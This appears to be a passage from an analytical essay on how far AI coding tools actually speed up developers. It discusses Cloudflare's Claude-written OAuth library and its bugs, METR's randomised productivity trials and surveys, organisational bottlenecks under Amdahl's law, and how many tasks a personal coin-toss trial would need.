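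Both sides argued most closely about an OAuth library that Cloudflare built with Anthropic's Claude. A library is a reusable body of code, and OAuth is a standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another without handing over their password. Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare's Workers service, needed the library in early 2025. In its documentation, he writes that he had been an AI sceptic who thought LLMs couldn't produce anything new (Cloudflare, 2025). He asked Claude to write the library, expecting terrible code that he could laugh at, but it "actually looked pretty good". When he found faults, he mostly told Claude to fix them. According to the documentation, Cloudflare's engineers checked every line against the relevant standards. Varda also published his instructions to Claude along with the code's history.

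That history shows how much the result depended on Varda. The library encrypts certain data about each user, then locks the encryption key so that only someone with a valid login token can unlock it. In Claude's first design, the information needed to unlock the key was stored beside it. Varda noticed this and told Claude a different way to lock the key. In a review posted on Hacker News, itsadok concluded that someone with less experience of cryptography would probably have missed the flaw.

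Bjarnason objected that the experiment had no control and that readers had to take Cloudflare's word for the quality of the code. colonCapitalDee replied that Cloudflare had developed the library in public, so anyone could read the code and compare it with the many OAuth libraries that people had written without AI. This answers the second objection but only part of the first, because the comparison can show whether Varda's library is any good but not how long he would have taken to write it by hand. The commenter conceded that the library might still turn out to be full of bugs, or might have succeeded only because the engineer was highly skilled.

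The library did contain a serious bug. When an application sends someone to log in with OAuth, it gives the login service an address to which the person should be returned with a code that grants access. The service has to check that the application registered this address beforehand, because otherwise an attacker can substitute another address and collect the code. The library made this check later in the process but not at the start, where it matters more. According to the official notice, Cloudflare's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), an attacker might in some circumstances have been able to impersonate a user who visited a malicious website. The notice adds that the author knew the rule well, thought about it a lot, and then "flubbed it". On the same day, Cloudflare's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) disclosed another flaw, which let attackers get round an additional protection against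 stolen login codes.

Varda joined the thread about Bjarnason's essay and took the blame. The missing check had been on his list of things to verify, and when someone reported the bug, he had replied that the library could not possibly have it. He said he would have been equally at fault if he had missed it in a human colleague's code. A commenter called kiitos was not satisfied and argued that the code fell short of what a senior expert should write and that review had failed to bring it up to that standard.

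The bug shows how code review can fail. An expert who knew exactly what to look for didn't notice it was missing and was confident it was there. The bug doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people do, since people make this mistake too and nobody knows whether Varda would have made it by hand. His confidence is a better example for Bjarnason than the bug, because it was sincere and well informed but false.

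Varda's estimate of the time he saved is harder to check. In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted on 2 June 2025, he said the work took a few days with AI and would have taken a few weeks, or perhaps months, by hand. In the discussion under the original comment, which Varda posted as kentonv, a user called srhtftw objected that the code's history ran from late February to late March, and suggested that Varda had done in one month what might have taken two. Varda answered that he had worked intensively on the library on only about five days, in between his other duties. Another programmer, 9dev, had written something similar mostly by hand in about two weeks of full-time work, with more still to do. On another occasion, Varda estimated the difference at two to five times, which would mean that five days of work with AI would have taken ten to 25 days by hand.

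These estimates vary widely, but even the lowest is a twofold gain with AI. Bias could more easily explain an apparent gain of 10% than one this large. Still, nobody measured how long the work would have taken without AI, and nipah suggested that Varda had finished quickly partly because the library lacked things it should have had.

Varda didn't claim that the result would generalise. He called the library "a pretty ideal use case", because OAuth is a well-known standard with a clear specification. AI had not saved him much time on Workers' core software, which he knew thoroughly, though he found it incredibly useful for navigating other people's code. An advocate fooled in the way Bjarnason describes would probably not report such mixed results. But philipwhiuk offered a less flattering explanation, that AI seems clever to people who know too little about a subject to see its mistakes.

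An expert produced a usable login library with an LLM, and a sceptic changed his mind after seeing code he had expected to be bad. This one case shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often. Programmers are more likely to hear about a surprising success than about the many attempts that people abandoned after an afternoon, and few of those who try have Varda's knowledge.

### Calls for better studies

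Some commenters on Hacker News were sympathetic. whatevermom wished more AI enthusiasts would read the essay, and fungiblecog thought people content with shoddy software would find an LLM miraculous. Ludic, in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, called Bjarnason "formidable" and borrowed a line of his to dismiss Ptacek's article. On Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, the reader who posted *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk* stressed that companies engineer the models to give plausible answers.

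agentultra gave the most useful defence, reading the essay as a complaint about evidence. agentultra wrote that anecdotes, blog posts and social media influencers can't reveal how AI affects productivity, so people who want to know should fund more and better studies. Luu had said much the same about programming languages. Experiments on languages cover only narrow circumstances, but Luu thought researchers should run more of them, as they do in other fields that study human behaviour. Some of Bjarnason's supporters drew conclusions without waiting for such studies. One called for controlled experiments on whether LLMs help developers produce working, maintainable code any faster, but in the same comment predicted that the code would very likely never be better than what they wrote themselves.

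*Confirmation bias in AI experimentation* (Wierda, April 2026), a set of slides for a discussion group at Stockholm University, cites the essay. It describes a doctoral student who needed to fit and plot some data and had working code after ten minutes with an LLM. One reaction was that this was great because it would otherwise have taken 30 minutes, and the other was that it was terrible because it would have taken five at most. Wierda points out that only the ten minutes actually happened, and treats both reactions as confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes.

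This improves on Bjarnason's account because it treats the sceptic the same way as the enthusiast, but the example doesn't quite prove bias. One reaction implies a saving of 20 minutes and the other a loss of five, and both could be correct if the two people had different skills. Readers can't tell from the story, which is a good reason not to rely on stories like it.

Wierda ends by asking whether people can test AI workflows in a way that allows for these biases without double-blind studies, in which neither the participants nor the researchers know who gets the treatment. Tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then timing the task, would at least provide measured times in place of the imagined five and 30 minutes.

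## How well people estimate what AI does to their speed

In July 2025, a few weeks after Bjarnason's essay appeared, the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports a trial that used a simulated coin toss to decide whether programmers could use AI on each task. The researchers also asked the programmers how much time they thought AI saved them. Bjarnason and his critics had argued about whether people misjudge this, and the trial measured how far off the programmers' estimates were.

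### The 2025 trial

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed work their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The coin toss came afterwards, so nobody could save the easy tasks for AI. On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

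For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts amounted to about 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes, but it had actually risen to about 119. After reading a detailed description of the trial, economics specialists predicted 61 minutes and machine learning specialists predicted 62.

METR's study covered only 16 people and 246 tasks, so chance could have affected the result a lot. Its confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 102 to 139 minutes, but the developers' estimate of 80 minutes is still well below that range.

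The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the times the tasks took, both with AI and without it. But they went wrong when they compared the two ways of working. Bjarnason's argument predicts this mistake, because nobody does the same task both ways. Doing the work did little to correct it, and their average estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% beforehand to 20% afterwards.

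METR's screen recordings suggest a more ordinary cause of the misjudgment than the psychic's tricks. On the AI tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output, and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may well seem to take less time, though METR could not establish whether the developers were trading speed for ease.

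The developers knew when they were using AI and logged their own hours, although METR could compare some of the logs with recordings. People who believe a tool is fast are more likely to under-record than over-record the time they spend with it, so such mistakes would have made the slowdown look smaller than it was.

The choice of developers and projects limits the result more. An expert who has known a huge program for years has less to gain from an assistant that lacks this knowledge, and the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising and thought that AI might bring large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments had found gains, including a 56% speed-up in one where programmers built a basic web server. But LLMs' training data probably includes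 many such servers, and few programmers spend most of their working time on exercises like that.

### Newer tools and the refusal to work without them

METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools that programmers have since replaced. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 82 minutes with it (interval 62 to 109). For the new recruits, the estimate was 96 minutes (interval 85 to 109). Both intervals include 100, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

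By then METR no longer trusted the method, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the rate to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. Some let an agent run while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

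METR concluded that its figures probably understate the benefit. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The inference depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and in the first trial they had been wrong about whether it helped at all. Refusing to work without a tool shows how much someone values it, not how much time it saves. Still, the developers in the first trial were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 (119 minutes against 80), and an error of that size could not make a useless tool seem to save 18 hours out of 20.

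Self-reported gains from AI have become much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to two times, depending on the wording.

Even if everyone answers accurately, speed and value can differ. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a report in six hours rather than eight, then spends an hour making an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. She has done 18 hours' worth of work in seven, so she can truthfully report working 2.6 times as fast. But she would never have made the chart without AI, and if nobody needs it, she has saved only one hour overall.

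Some respondents probably exaggerated. Seven gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could check the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may also have overreacted to it or had work less suited to AI. The sample is also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

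When METR published the survey in May 2026, it knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both self-reports and experimental measurements of the same outcome from the same people. The best estimate of the error in self-reports therefore comes from 16 developers. Surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant surveys are more recent, so better tools may explain some of the difference. If respondents to METR's survey overestimated by the same factor as those 16 developers, a reported threefold gain in speed would really be about twofold. Nobody has established whether that factor holds for newer tools or larger gains.

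METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold difference. This was a pilot on a single task, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI. But it suggests that a measurement made with one year's tools is of little use for judging the next year's.

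### Faster tasks and slower organisations

Scientists also report saving time. In a survey described in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 researchers estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week would then be doing what used to take about 47, a gain of about 18%. These are the scientists' own estimates, and an error as large as the one in METR's first trial would more than eliminate the gain. Google, which sells AI models, helped run the study.

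Google has reported much less progress in its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, which includes much more than writing code. Google also found that AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

These findings are compatible, because a large gain on one part of a job can be a small gain on the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the project takes 80 days, which is 1.25 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take 70 days. If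 AI triples the coding speed but the additional code needs ten more days of review, the project takes 90 days. And if the coding happens while colleagues wait for a long experiment to finish, speeding it up might not shorten the project.

The scientists' answers fit this pattern. Codreanu and colleagues found that researchers had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent substantial time checking AI output. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the kinds of task that AI may not yet do very well still limit discovery. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) makes the same point, but 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that research tasks would take less time, but that doesn't guarantee faster discovery.

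Software companies show a similar gap. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, CircleCI, which runs automated tests on code, analysed 28 million of its customers' test runs. Activity had risen by 59% overall but fallen by 7% for the median team on the main branch, the shared version of the code that a team builds its product from. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching rise in the software they released.

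*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers' gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing changes, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per change all grew several times faster than those gains. The paper is not wholly reliable, since it describes METR's estimate for the returning developers as essentially unchanged when it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. The Faros percentages are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Doubling a ten-minute review adds ten minutes, which is less than the thirty minutes saved by cutting 10% from a five-hour task. None of the Faros figures come from a randomised trial, so teams that use AI heavily may also differ in other ways.

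AI does seem to speed up some organisations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

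Google's position has become less clear too. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in AI's growing capabilities. This is a self-report from someone with a product to promote, and it includes no figure. The October finding comes from a safety report that treats faster AI research as a risk, so Google had a reason to welcome a low figure there.

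It is still unclear why gains on particular problems have not sped up progress more in some fields. In August 2026, METR (2026) noted that researchers had used an LLM to improve on the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR would have expected such a technique to speed up progress considerably and found it "somewhat of a puzzle" that it had not.

### What a personal trial could detect

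A developer who runs the coin-toss trial on herself can borrow some details from METR. Before any toss, she lists her tasks and forecasts how long each will take. She includes corrections after review in each task's time, then compares the two groups of tasks.

The main obstacle is that her tasks vary so much in how long they take. Suppose the logarithms of her task times have a standard deviation of 0.8. If a typical task takes an hour, about two thirds of her tasks take between 27 minutes and two and a quarter hours. To detect an r-fold difference in speed, she needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (ln r)² tasks in each group. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real r-fold difference.

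| Difference in speed | Tasks in each group | Working days, at four tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | about 300 | 150 |
| Twofold | about 21 | 11 |
| Threefold | about 9 | 5 |
| Fivefold | about 4 | 2 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for very small groups, so five or six tasks per group would be safer for a fivefold difference. The assumed variation of 0.8 seems realistic. Forecasts as accurate as those in METR's first trial would remove about a third of the variance. The same assumptions then give an interval of about 1% to 40% around the trial's 19% slowdown, very close to the 2% to 39% that METR found. With such forecasts, the developer would need about 190 tasks per group instead of 300 to detect a 1.2-fold difference.

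Noise alone can therefore hide a modest effect from one person, even an unbiased one. By the time she finishes 600 tasks, or even 380, she will probably be using a different model. A shorter trial can also mislead her. If AI makes her 1.2 times as fast and she tests it on 42 tasks, she has only about one chance in nine of getting a statistically significant result, and any such result will show a difference of at least 1.6-fold. Large effects are much easier to detect. Anyone who believes that AI makes them three times as fast, like the median respondent in METR's survey, could test that in about a week. Testing the twofold to fivefold gain that Varda estimated at Cloudflare would take between two days and a little over two weeks.

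The coin toss prevents the developer from giving AI the tasks that suit it best, and the clock saves her from having to remember how long they took. A complete log also keeps a few memorable successes from outweighing the failures. But knowing which tasks involve AI can affect how hard she works, and she may be tempted, like METR's participants, to leave out tasks she would hate to do by hand, or to abandon them when the coin rules out AI. If she stops the trial as soon as she likes the result, it will favour whatever she already believed, so she should fix the number of tasks in advance.

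Timing also doesn't measure differences in the work itself. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they were using AI. A colleague could grade the changes without knowing which involved AI, and reviewers could log the time they spend reviewing, but the results would still not include bugs that appear a year later.
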